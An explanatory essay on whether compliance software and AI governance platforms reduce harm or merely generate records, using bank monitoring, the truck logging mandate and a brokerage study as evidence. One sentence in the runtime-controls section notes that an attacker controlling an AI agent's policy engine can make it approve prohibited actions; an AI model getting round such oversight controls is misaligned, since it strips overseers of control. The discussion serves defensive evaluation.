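# Does automated compliance software make AI safer or only produce paperwork?

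## What automated compliance tools do in banks and in AI companies

Regtech, short for regulatory technology, is technology that a firm buys or builds mainly to comply with regulation. Banks use it to screen customers, monitor payments for signs of crime and send reports to their supervisors. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence have begun to buy related software called AI governance platforms. These list an organisation's AI systems, identify which rules apply to each, collect evidence of controls and sometimes enforce policies while the systems run. Both kinds of tool automate work that lawyers, compliance officers and auditors would otherwise do by hand.

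Banks had compliance software before 2008, but that year's financial crisis turned it into an industry. *FinTech, RegTech, and the Reconceptualization of Financial Regulation* (Arner, Barberis and Buckley, 2017) attributes regtech to the combination of post-crisis rule changes and new information technology. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, reported in *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020) that banks faced heavier reporting duties under laws such as the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the MiFID II directive in the European Union, with serious consequences for failing to meet them. Meanwhile, cloud storage and machine learning made it cheaper to sift large amounts of data. In a survey, the Board's members named fraud detection, reporting, risk management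 and anti-money-laundering work as the main uses of regtech in the firms they supervise.

### The rules behind the demand

Much of the demand for automated compliance tools in US banking comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that has since been amended. The law requires financial institutions to keep certain records, report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and report suspicious activity, according to *The Bank Secrecy Act*, a summary by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

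For AI, the most demanding text is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it bans nine practices and attaches duties to high-risk uses such as credit scoring. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that are meant to detail these duties, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Vendors that advertise support for the act are therefore mapping their products to a law for which most of the technical standards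 do not exist yet.

Companies also work from two documents that are not laws. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them, as *AI Trust OS* (2026) notes. Such frameworks specify what organisations should assure but not how to produce the evidence, which is the central complaint of *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026). Much of the AI governance software on sale is meant to help organisations produce that evidence.

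### From a rule to a prevented harm

A rule prevents harm only if someone turns it into a control, the control monitors or blocks conduct, someone acts on what the control detects, the firm keeps a record, and an outsider checks that record.

US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, which gives criminals a reason to split a large sum into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. A bank that suspects structuring or money laundering must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if at least $5,000 is involved. US financial institutions use SARs to tell the government about transactions they suspect are linked to crime.

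The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes the manual that US bank examiners share. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* includes an example of a control that misses its target. A filter that raises an alert only when a customer's cash for the day passes $10,000 will miss the typical structurer, who stays just under that amount. A different filter might add up deposits of about $3,000 and raise an alert when they reach $30,000 over 15 days. Either filter would let the bank tick a box marked "cash monitoring", but only the second has much chance of catching the conduct that the rule is about.

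The alert then goes to an analyst, who compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer. Bank staff decide whether to file a SAR, write and submit it if they file, and keep monitoring the account. FFIEC treats these steps as separate components of one system and warns that a breakdown in any of them can damage the reporting. It also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it. The bank documents its filters and the reasons for its thresholds, and someone independent should validate that the system detects suspicious activity. Government examiners, following FFIEC procedures, identify which customers, products and services the system covers.

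Even a well-written SAR doesn't stop a crime unless an investigator uses it or the bank acts on its own suspicion. This distinction between output and outcome matters for every tool in this field. Compliance output is the reports, alerts, logs, certificates and completed checklists that a compliance process produces. The outcome is the harm that the rule exists to reduce, such as fraud losses, laundered money or injuries caused by an AI system. Software makers can count output easily because their products generate it.

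The AI Act will require the same steps for a lender's credit-scoring model. Its developer must turn a general duty to manage risk into specific tests and limits, monitor the model in use, correct or withdraw it when it goes wrong, and keep records that an authority can inspect. The tests and records will only get a faulty model out of use if someone at the lender has the power to withdraw it.

### Five kinds of tool

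Commercial products bundle several functions. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) examined ten prominent AI governance platforms and found largely the same components: a registry of AI systems, risk assessments, automated model tests and questionnaires about particular laws. It helps a buyer or an examiner to consider each function separately and identify where on the path it operates.

Monitoring and alerting tools track conduct and flag possible problems. They include the bank's deposit filters and more adaptive systems that compare a customer with a peer group or with the account's own history. The Financial Stability Board describes a product that learns from analysts' past decisions to reduce false alerts when a bank screens customers' names. In an AI company, a monitoring tool may track a model's error rate. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for turning the AI Act's requirements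 into software checks, gives the example of a model card (a short document describing a model) that reports a 3% rate of hallucinations, or invented answers, and stays the same when the rate in live use rises to 9%. A tool that kept measuring the rate could raise an alert, but someone would still have to act on it.

Regulatory reporting tools help companies prepare reports and submit them to the authorities. In November 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England showed that they could convert a small set of reporting instructions into code, which a machine then used to find and return the required data from a simulated version of a firm's systems. A pilot with real banks followed. In AI, *Traccia* (2026) presents a platform that fills in entries for the EU's database of AI systems, ready for a person to upload. Such tools can save a lot of typing and prevent copying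 errors, but they affect a company's conduct only if a supervisor reads the report and responds.

Evidence collection tools gather proof that controls exist, usually for an auditor or a certifier. A bank that hands data to an outside software company will often ask it for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses whether the company's security and related controls meet set criteria. To gather this evidence, the company may buy a product such as Vanta, which covers more than 35 frameworks and, according to Yang and colleagues, starts at $14,000 a year. *Traccia* offers an AI counterpart that combines policy settings, run histories, incident reports and records of human supervision in one file, links the entries to articles of the AI Act and seals the file with a cryptographic hash. The hash lets an auditor detect later changes to the file, but it doesn't show whether the evidence was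 complete or relevant when the software collected it.

Questionnaires that classify legal duties are used at the first stage of compliance, when a firm works out which rules apply to it. The closest equivalent in finance is software for following and interpreting rules, which the US brokerage regulator FINRA calls "regulatory intelligence". FINRA's 2018 white paper, *Technology Based Innovations for Regulatory Compliance (“RegTech”) in the Securities Industry*, lists it among the five most prominent uses of regtech in that industry. For AI, the standard example is a compliance checker, a tool that uses a description of an AI system to identify which legal duties apply or assess whether the system meets them. The European Commission released one in October 2025 (*Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). Users answer a series of questions and receive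 what the law firm RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* calls indicative assessments. The Czech Telecommunication Office cautions that the result is neither legal advice nor the Commission's official position, and the Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* still carries a beta label. A more basic limit is that the checker classifies the system the user describes, which may differ from the one the company runs.

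Runtime controls can block or change what a system does while it operates, so they can prevent harm without waiting for anyone to read an alert. Some banks let customers open accounts remotely and use software that judges whether a photographed identity document is genuine and compares it with live video of the applicant's face. If the bank requires applicants to pass this check before it opens an account, the check can stop impostors from getting one. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "policy engine" that evaluates the agent's sequence of steps against the organisation's policies. The engine logs the agent's actions, its own decisions and the policy version in force. The paper also warns that an attacker who takes over the engine can make it approve prohibited actions.

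Companies also run automated tests on models before release or at intervals afterwards. Banks use software to validate the models that estimate credit risk, and AI governance platforms test models for fairness, accuracy and robustness. A failed test protects people only if the company requires models to pass before release.

### The market for AI governance platforms

Spending on AI governance software is small compared with what banks spend on compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers all financial-crime compliance costs, of which software is only one part. *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026),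 a February forecast from Gartner, which sells research to technology buyers, puts spending on AI governance at $492 million in 2026 and above $1 billion by 2030, or growth of roughly a fifth each year. The projections are loose, because Gartner uses the $1 billion figure both for spending on AI governance and for the total compliance spending that AI regulation will cause, which should be much larger. The release also includes a survey favourable to AI governance platforms.

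Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (17 June 2026) compares 13 vendors, including IBM, SAP and ServiceNow and specialists such as Credo AI, Holistic AI, Monitaur and Saidot. Not all vendors disclose their prices, and the disclosed prices vary widely. Yang and colleagues found a basic plan from VerifyWise at $799 a month and Collibra's product at $170,000 a year. Gartner scores the platforms on 13 capabilities, including evidence collection, audit trail, policy enforcement, ease of implementation and a business-friendly user experience, but not on incidents avoided. Buyers can use such a comparison to find the platform with the better functions, but they need other evidence of its effect on harm.

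### Two rival claims

People who favour automation argue that it makes checking cheap and continuous, so that firms catch more harm. A human audit checks a sample at one moment, and in AI the evidence may be six months old by the time an auditor asks for it, according to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*. Software can examine every transaction, or every answer a model gives. Marino and Lane (2026) make the strongest claim in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, that AI systems will only realistically comply with regulation through algorithms that run throughout a system's life and steer it as conditions change. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI agents to attack other AI systems in search of flaws, run safety evaluations, monitor for incidents and file the required disclosures, all at falling cost. Some costs have already fallen. A tool built by Yang and colleagues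 compares a description of an AI system with five major policies in under two minutes for about $3. Small firms can afford a check at that price, and large firms can repeat it after every change.

Sceptics answer that the tools only make records easier to produce. They worry about symbolic compliance, meaning policies and records that signal obedience to a rule without changing the conduct it governs. When a risk assessment took a specialist two weeks, its existence was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the risk. A document that software fills in from a template is weaker evidence still. The Financial Stability Board, though broadly hopeful about regtech, warned that heavy reliance on such tools could favour "the risk that can be measured, rather than the risk that matters".

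When FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to reform anti-money-laundering programmes, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had too long asked financial institutions to measure success by "the volume of paperwork" instead of their ability to stop illicit finance. He was criticising government supervision and arguing for lighter rules, and his remark did not mention software. But if supervisors reward volume, banks have a strong reason to buy software that produces it. The reform has moved slowly, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), from late October, still describes the banking agencies' parallel changes as proposals.

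O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish the administrative costs of compliance, which come from producing and processing paperwork, from the substantive costs of changing the product, such as re-engineering it to meet a safety standard. Automation clearly lowers administrative costs. It may also lower substantive costs when it finds a fault early or repairs it. But a company can save on administration without changing its product. For example, its compliance platform could record a rise in a model's hallucination rate from 3% to 9%, timed to the minute, and seal the log with a hash while the model kept answering customers.

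## Deciding what would count as an improvement

A buyer who watches the vendor's demonstration before deciding how to test the product will probably judge it by the figures on its dashboard, because those are readily available. It is better to write the test down first. A usable test specifies the harm, the number used to measure it, who collects that number, which firms or periods will serve as a comparison, how long the comparison will run, and how large a change would justify the price. It also specifies a result that would count as failure, since a buyer who can't think of one isn't really testing the tool.

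Violations that a firm has found and fixed are a middle level between compliance output and outcome. Here are the three levels for a bank that wants to catch structuring and for a lender that uses an AI credit-scoring model.

| Level | Bank | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Number of alerts and SARs | Number of fairness tests and completed risk assessments |
| Intermediate measure | Structuring schemes that the bank found and stopped | Faulty scores that the lender found and corrected |
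| Outcome | Money that criminals launder through the bank | Creditworthy people who fail to get a loan |

Intermediate measures are more informative than outputs because they change only when somebody acts. But they reflect changes in harm only if the violation leads to the harm and fixing it doesn't move the harm elsewhere. If a bank closes a launderer's account and the launderer opens another at a different bank, the first bank's figures improve but the amount of money laundered stays the same. Measuring outcomes avoids this problem, but outcomes are often slow to appear or, like the total amount of money laundered, impossible to count. Most tests will therefore have to rely on intermediate measures, and whoever writes the test should explain why a change in the measure would be expected to change the harm.

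### Why recorded violations mislead

The number of recorded violations depends on how many occur and what share the firm detects. Suppose a firm commits 100 violations in a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 20. The next year, after buying a monitoring tool, it commits 80 and detects 50%, so it records 40. Recorded violations have doubled, but harm has fallen by a fifth, assuming each violation does the same damage. A board that looked only at the records would think the tool had failed.

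The opposite mistake, taking worse detection for fewer violations, is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to complain about it. If violations stay at 100 but detection falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because staff have learned how to avoid the filter, recorded violations fall from 20 to 10 and the dashboard shows an improvement.

A firm that knew its detection rates could correct the distortion by dividing the number of recorded violations by the detection rate. That gives 100 violations before (20 / 0.2) and 80 after (40 / 0.5). The firm can estimate a detection rate with a seeded test, planting known violations and counting how many the tool catches. The test needs to be fairly large. If the tool catches 10 of 20 planted violations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 27% to 73%. The 40 recorded violations could then represent anywhere from 55 to 147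 actual ones, and the firm couldn't tell whether its conduct had improved or got worse. If the tool catches 100 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 70 to 93, just enough to show a fall from 100. This calculation still ignores chance variation in the records and assumes that planted violations are about as hard to spot as real ones.

### Why rewards spoil a measure

A measure can track harm quite well until someone's bonus or licence depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

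An honest team can report a higher score while leaving serious faults in its product. Suppose an AI company's tests turn up 100 faults, ten of them serious. A serious fault takes ten days to fix, a trivial one takes a day, and the team has 100 days. If managers judge the team by the harm it prevents, it will fix the ten serious faults and close 10% of the list. If they judge it by the share of faults closed, it will fix all 90 trivial faults and one serious one. It will then report 91% closed, although nine serious faults remain in the product.

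Banks face the same pressure, which can lead them to file too many reports or too few. When supervisors reward the volume of suspicious activity reports (SARs), staff file on doubtful cases to be safe. When managers reward a low rate of false alarms, staff can raise the thresholds until the software stops flagging real cases as well as false ones. A partial remedy is to judge the tool by a measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay, and to have someone outside the team collect it from a random sample of cases. Seeded tests need the same protection, because a vendor that knows which violations the tester plants can tune the product to catch those.

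### How little a clean year proves

Serious failures are rare at any one firm, so a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose 50 firms use a tool for a year and none has an incident. If each firm independently has a chance *p* of an incident in a year, the chance that none of the 50 has one is (1 − *p*)^50, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 5.8%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation. After *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/50, or 6%. The clean year is therefore compatible with each firm having an incident about every 17 years.

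Suppose the true rate is 2% whether or not a firm uses the tool. The chance of a year without incidents is then 0.98^50, or about 36%, even though the tool has no effect. A vendor with several years to choose from will usually have an incident-free year to advertise.

Larger samples help, but slowly. Ruling out an incident rate above 1% a year takes about 300 firm-years without an incident, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Showing that a tool lowers the rate takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to follow about 2,300 firms with the tool and 2,300 without it for a year.

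The problem is probably worse for AI than this arithmetic implies, because many companies build on the same few models. A hidden flaw in one of those models could cause incidents at all 50 firms in the same week, so 50 clean records before then are little more evidence of safety than one.

When harms are too rare to analyse, evaluators usually count a more frequent event that comes before them. A lender, for example, can count the refusals that its staff overturn on review instead of waiting for a lawsuit. The conclusions then depend again on the link between the intermediate measure and the outcome.

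### Which studies deserve more weight

User surveys, in which people who have a tool report whether things are going well, rank lowest because respondents grade their own work and firms that buy tools differ from firms that don't.

The most prominent figure in favour of AI governance platforms comes from a Gartner survey of 360 organisations. In the February release that carries its spending forecast, Gartner reported that organisations that had deployed such a platform were 3.4 times more likely to "achieve high effectiveness in AI governance". Gartner doesn't explain in the release how it measured effectiveness, and presumably the respondents rated it themselves. An earlier release from Gartner (2025) describes what looks like the same survey, conducted in May and June 2025 with 360 respondents from organisations with at least 250 full-time employees, in every industry except IT software.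 In another release, Gartner (2025) identifies its 360 respondents from those two months as IT application leaders. Some people in that job will have chosen or run the platform they were in effect rating.

Self-selection could account for much of the ratio. Suppose the platforms do nothing, and 70% of well-run organisations report high effectiveness, compared with 10% of the others. If three-quarters of platform users are well run, but only a tenth of non-users are, then 55% of users and 16% of non-users will report high effectiveness, a ratio of 3.4. Those assumptions are lopsided, so concluding that the platforms have no effect would be rash. But the survey can't separate self-selection from a real effect, and even a real effect would be on how managers rate their governance. Gartner did not report whether platform users had fewer incidents.

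A before-and-after comparison is somewhat better because it can use recorded events instead of opinions, but other things change too. A bank may install new software in the same quarter that it hires 30 analysts. Firms also tend to buy a tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better even without the tool.

Researchers can deal with part of this by comparing firms that adopted the tool with firms that were unaffected. In this method, called difference-in-differences, they measure the change in each group and subtract one from the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Researchers have done this with US brokerage firms after a rule change that affected only some of them. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That is easier to believe when a law required firms to adopt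 it than when they chose to.

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ only by chance. Economists have run one on auditors. A large bank could randomly choose which of its branches get the tool, and an AI company could send a random half of its customer conversations through a runtime control and compare complaints between the two halves. For rare disasters, a trial needs the large samples described above, as any other study would.

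The seeded test doesn't fit neatly into this order. It provides the best evidence available on whether a tool detects a particular violation, because the tester knows the right answer. It can also be cheap enough for a buyer to run before signing a contract. But it doesn't show whether anyone acts on the alert or whether harm falls, so a buyer also needs one of the comparative designs.

### The truck logging mandate

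American trucking is the clearest example of compliance improving while safety did not. Federal hours-of-service rules limit how long truck drivers may work, to keep exhausted drivers off the road. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation required nearly all drivers to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which records driving time from the truck's engine and its GPS position. Strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The department had committed itself to an outcome in advance, estimating in 2015 that a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

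Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this in the *Journal of Operations Management*. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group and compared them with smaller carriers, most of which had waited until the law required the devices.

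Hours violations fell sharply, by 43% among carriers with a single truck. The three researchers gave the underlying rates in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article about an earlier version of the work. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The rate dropped to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, then levelled off. The fall is probably real, because electronic logs should make violations easier for inspectors to see, which on its own would have raised the recorded rate.

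Crashes did not fall after electronic logging devices became mandatory. In the raw counts, owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, while large carriers had a slight, statistically insignificant drop. A good year for freight could produce that pattern by putting more small carriers on the road, so the researchers adjusted for the volume of shipments and the number of registered carriers. Small carriers still showed no improvement relative to large ones. The university's press office headlined its release *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, but the evidence that crashes rose is weaker than the evidence that they did not fall.

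They attribute this to drivers making up for lost time. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul, so a limit they can no longer fudge costs them money unless they drive faster. The devices recorded hours but not speeding or tailgating. In the published study, unsafe-driving violations rose by 26% among single-truck carriers. The raw count for owner-operators rose by about 43%, from 248 a week to 356, but the control group matters because violations also rose by 6.5% among large carriers, which the mandate can hardly explain. Scott and his colleagues call the shift "offense displacement". Anyone who judged the mandate by hours violations alone would have declared it a success. The same thing could happen at a lender that monitors its AI model for bias in loan approvals but never checks the interest rates the model sets, so a good test includes at least one kind of misconduct that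 the tool does not watch.

Because the government chose the date, the study avoids much of the self-selection that affects voluntary adoption. But a driver with one truck may react to a busy year differently from a fleet with thousands, and the data stop five months after strict enforcement began.

A later study, Elking's *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (2022), reached a similar conclusion. It used difference-in-differences on road deaths and found that the mandate did not reduce them and may have raised them. The lack of a measured reduction is weaker evidence against the mandate than it sounds, because more than 4,000 people a year were dying in crashes involving large trucks, and chance alone moves a count that size by sixty or seventy from one year to the next. Even if the department's forecast was exactly right, a saving of 26 lives would have been too small to detect.

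But before the mandate, in a group of 11 medium and large carriers, trucks with the devices had an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without them, after adjustment for other safety equipment. That result may well hold for companies whose managers read the data and act on it, but not for an owner-operator who buys the cheapest device because the law requires one.

The rise in speeding is also in dispute. An analyst interviewed for CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a sharp fall in speeding violations across the industry. He credited tracking systems, often installed with the logging devices, that report a truck's speed to the carrier's office. His count doesn't refute Scott and his colleagues, because it combines large fleets with the small carriers that the mandate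 affected most, and more than three of his eight "before" months fell after the mandate had started. He did not contest the findings on crashes.

In a report to Congress, the Department of Transportation concluded that it could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of other changes in the same period. FreightWaves' *DOT*, a news story about the report, gives the share of driver inspections with an hours violation as 1.19% in December 2017 and about 0.77% four years later. But the hours rules changed in September 2020, the pandemic brought exemptions, and a new database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations came into use. The rule change also means the two violation rates can't be compared directly, since conduct that was a violation in 2017 may have been legal in 2021.

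The two sides of the industry have since argued from different measures, violations and crashes. FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* reports that the American Trucking Associations defended the mandate by citing a drop of more than half in hours violations. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association did not dispute that compliance had improved, but replied that no data suggested the devices reduced crashes. That reply goes too far, given the results from before the mandate. Still, the large carriers' figure does not answer it, because violations are only an intermediate measure and the objection is about the outcome.

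More recently, the records themselves have come into doubt. In November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which enforces the mandate, took 133 devices off its approved list, the most it has ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegation that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter. Nobody knows how common such practices were in 2018, but if they were already common, part of the recorded fall in hours violations came from falsified logs.

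Federal crash investigators concluded that fatigue from excessive driving time was the probable cause of a crash that killed three people in Virginia in December 2022, and that fake logs had contributed to it, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements*. It is much less clear how many crashes accurate logs would prevent. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance analysed inspections from May 2026 and estimated that carriers cited for tampering had a crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers. The alliance warned that this was only an association. Inspectors also ordered those carriers' vehicles off the road more often, and falsifying logs doesn't cause mechanical faults such as worn brakes. Some of these carriers probably neglect safety in general and would crash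 more often even with accurate logs.

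## Checking whether misconduct falls: the evidence from US brokerage firms

Recorded violations fell after truckers had to install logging devices, but crashes did not. The results were better at US brokerage firms, where a new rule pushed some firms to improve the systems that track their capital and their customers' assets. Those firms then received fewer complaints about how they sold investments, a subject the rule didn't cover. Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, in *RegTech* (2024), measured both the spending on these systems and the complaints. Theirs is the best evidence so far that compliance technology can reduce misconduct in finance, though it doesn't show how much of the drop in complaints was due to the technology.

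### A rule for brokers that hold customers' money

Broker-dealers, or brokers, trade securities for customers and for themselves. About 5% of them hold their customers' cash and securities, which the industry calls "carrying" customer assets. The rest must promptly pass anything they receive to another broker. A carrying broker can steal or misuse what it holds. Bernard Madoff's firm was a carrying broker, and so was MF Global, whose failure exposed problems with how it separated customers' assets from its own.

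The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, responded by amending Rule 17a-5, the rule on brokers' annual reports. The change took effect on 1 June 2014. According to the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Reports* (2017), a guide for small firms, a broker that holds customer assets must now file a compliance report that covers its internal controls and describes any material weakness in them. An independent accountant examines certain statements in the report. A broker that claims an exemption from the customer-protection rule instead files an exemption report, which the accountant only reviews, a lighter check than an examination.

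Carrying brokers already had to hold enough capital and keep customers' assets separate. Now their managers also had to state that the firm's controls would prevent a breach of these rules or detect it promptly. Many of these firms ran systems they had built years earlier and struggled to show auditors how those systems produced a given figure. Some therefore bought enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a company's finances, reporting, operations and staff records in one system and logs who changed what.

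Charoenwong and colleagues used non-carrying brokers as a control group. Both kinds of broker charge similar fees, most customers probably don't know which kind they are dealing with, and brokers almost never switch from one kind to the other. All of them appear in BrokerCheck, a public database of complaints and sanctions run by the brokerage regulator FINRA. But carrying brokers are much larger, averaging about 1,470 employees compared with 139 at the others. They are also more likely to receive complaints. In a typical year, 21% of them had at least one, compared with 9% of the others. Still, the two groups followed similar trends before the rule.

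For broker *i* in year *t*, from 2010 to 2017, the researchers estimated:

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *d*(district, *t*) + *β* × Post(*t*) × Carrying(*i*) + controls + error

Here *y* is the outcome, such as whether the broker had a complaint that year. *a* removes permanent differences between brokers, and *d* removes anything that affected all brokers in the same FINRA district in the same year. Post is 1 from 2014 onwards and Carrying is 1 for brokers that hold customer assets, so *β* is the extra change in *y* at those brokers after the rule. The controls include size, staff tenure and the share of staff with past complaints.

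### More spending and fewer complaints

These are the main estimates of *β*.

| Measure | Extra change at brokers that hold customer assets |
|---|---|
| First-time adoption of ERP software | +16.3 percentage points |
| Number of servers | +19% |
| IT budget | +24% |
| Net income as a share of pre-rule capital | −13.7 percentage points |
| Yearly chance of a customer complaint | −4.4 percentage points |
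| Yearly chance of customer-reported misconduct | −3.6 percentage points |
| Yearly chance of a complaint alleging damages of $5,000 or more | −4.3 percentage points |

The results are easy to misread because declines in percentage points are sometimes reported as percentages. The ratio used to measure profits fell by 14 points, roughly a third of its average of about 40% across all brokers, but the researchers describe this as a 14% decline. The chance of having any complaint in a year fell by 4.4 points, about a fifth of the carrying brokers' average of 21%, and misconduct fell by a similar proportion. Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, a university news story, reports these as "4% declines", which sounds as if a firm with 100 complaints would now have 96. The researchers may have caused this confusion, because they sometimes write "4.4%" where they mean points.

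The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 7.3 points, so the true fall could be modest or very large. Most changes in method alter the estimate little. Matching brokers on size and business model gives 4.1 to 4.6 points, and allowing larger brokers to follow their own trend gives 3.9. However, when the researchers summarised an earlier draft in Oxford Law Blogs' *RegTech* in 2022, they put the fall in the likelihood of a complaint at 2.3%. The published estimate is nearly twice as large.

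Most of the study's data came from customers rather than the software. This is a strength because a vendor can adjust what its dashboard shows but can't easily stop a customer from complaining to FINRA. The researchers count only resolved customer-reported incidents as misconduct, which leaves out pending complaints.

Even so, complaints can fall without any change in conduct. Some of the new tools let customers chat with the broker online, and a broker that answers quickly may settle a grievance before it becomes a formal complaint. That would be better service, but it wouldn't mean fewer employees gave bad advice. Other tools increase complaints, for instance by making it easier for customers to see the commissions they paid.

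The measure also misses most changes in the number of complaints at the largest firms, because it records only whether a firm had any complaint in a year. A firm with thousands of employees will have at least one almost every year, so a fall from 60 complaints to 30 would not show up.

### Why a custody rule changed sales conduct

The most common incidents on BrokerCheck involve unsuitable recommendations (21%), misrepresentation (18%) and unauthorised activity (15%). These have little to do with whether the broker holds enough capital. Charoenwong and colleagues explain the connection by pointing out that several departments can use the same data at once, so a broker's sales supervisors can also use the records it puts in order for the SEC.

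Suppose a new data system costs $100,000. A tool that tracks how employees deal with customers costs another $20,000, needs the data system to work, and would save $30,000 in settlements. Without the rule, the broker buys neither, because it would spend $120,000 to save $30,000. Once the rule forces the broker to buy the data system, it buys the tool too, because spending another $20,000 saves $30,000. The rule then costs the broker a net $90,000 instead of $100,000.

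Brokers' purchases fit this account. After the rule, carrying brokers became 3 percentage points more likely to have software for managing communications and about 10.5 points more likely in any year to add a customer-tracking tool to their websites. Such tools let a supervisor compare an employee's emails with the trades in a customer's account and notice, for example, daily trading in a retired customer's account. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in software for payroll and job applications, which has no bearing on customers, so carrying brokers were not simply buying more software of every kind.

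Something similar could happen in AI. If a regulator required a lender to keep an accurate register of its models and their decisions, the lender might be able to add a tool that looks for unfair refusals cheaply. But the brokers seem to have gained from tools aimed at conduct, which the rule did not require, so a lender that bought only the register would have little reason to expect fewer unfair refusals.

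### How much of the fall came from technology

In *Discussion*, a set of comments on an earlier draft, Zhang (2022) asked whether the study measures the effect of technology or of regulation. A manager who has to sign a statement about the firm's controls may supervise everyone more closely, with or without new software. Zhang wanted to know whether carrying brokers that bought technology did better than those that met the rule by older methods. In their 2022 summary, the researchers reported larger falls in misconduct at firms that invested more. But those firms chose how much to invest, so they may also have been better run.

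The published study uses an instrumental variable, an outside change that affects one thing and so lets researchers trace what follows from it. Here the rule is the outside change, and it affects each broker's technology, measured by an index of servers, ERP software and customer-tracking tools. The method works only if the rule affected complaints solely through technology, and Charoenwong and colleagues say they can't be certain that it did.

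Their calculation doesn't test whether technology caused the fall in complaints. With one instrument, the estimate is the fall in complaints divided by the rise in the index (4.42 / 0.173, or about 25.6 percentage points per unit of the index), so it only puts the earlier result on a new scale. The estimate is also suspiciously large. If a broker's index rose by one standard deviation (0.78), its yearly chance of a complaint would fall by 20 percentage points, nearly all of the carrying brokers' 21% average. Either the index leaves out much of the technology that mattered, or the rule also worked in other ways.

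ERP software can't explain the fall by itself either. Nearly 60% of carrying brokers had no ERP software before the rule, and 22% of those had adopted it by 2017, or about 13% of all carrying brokers. If the adopters were typical and complaints against them had stopped completely, the overall complaint rate would have dropped by less than three percentage points.

The researchers tested several rival explanations, including that regulators had started to watch carrying brokers more closely. If they had, they would probably have concentrated on brokers that sell to ordinary households, and the complaints that regulators themselves report should have changed there. Customer complaints did fall mainly at those brokers, by almost six points, but regulator-reported complaints stayed flat. The broker's distance from the nearest FINRA office also made no difference. This evidence against closer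 scrutiny as the explanation is decent but not decisive, because scrutiny deters some misconduct and uncovers more of the rest, and the two effects could cancel out in the number of regulator-reported complaints.

Auditors might also have become stricter. If so, complaints should have fallen most at brokers whose auditors avoid clients with bad records or have an office nearby. The researchers found neither pattern, but the result on avoiding clients with bad records is weak evidence because its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points, and the fall to be explained is 4.4 points. Banking reforms that took effect in the same years are a less likely cause, because the fall was slightly larger (4.8 points) when the researchers left out brokers affiliated with banks.

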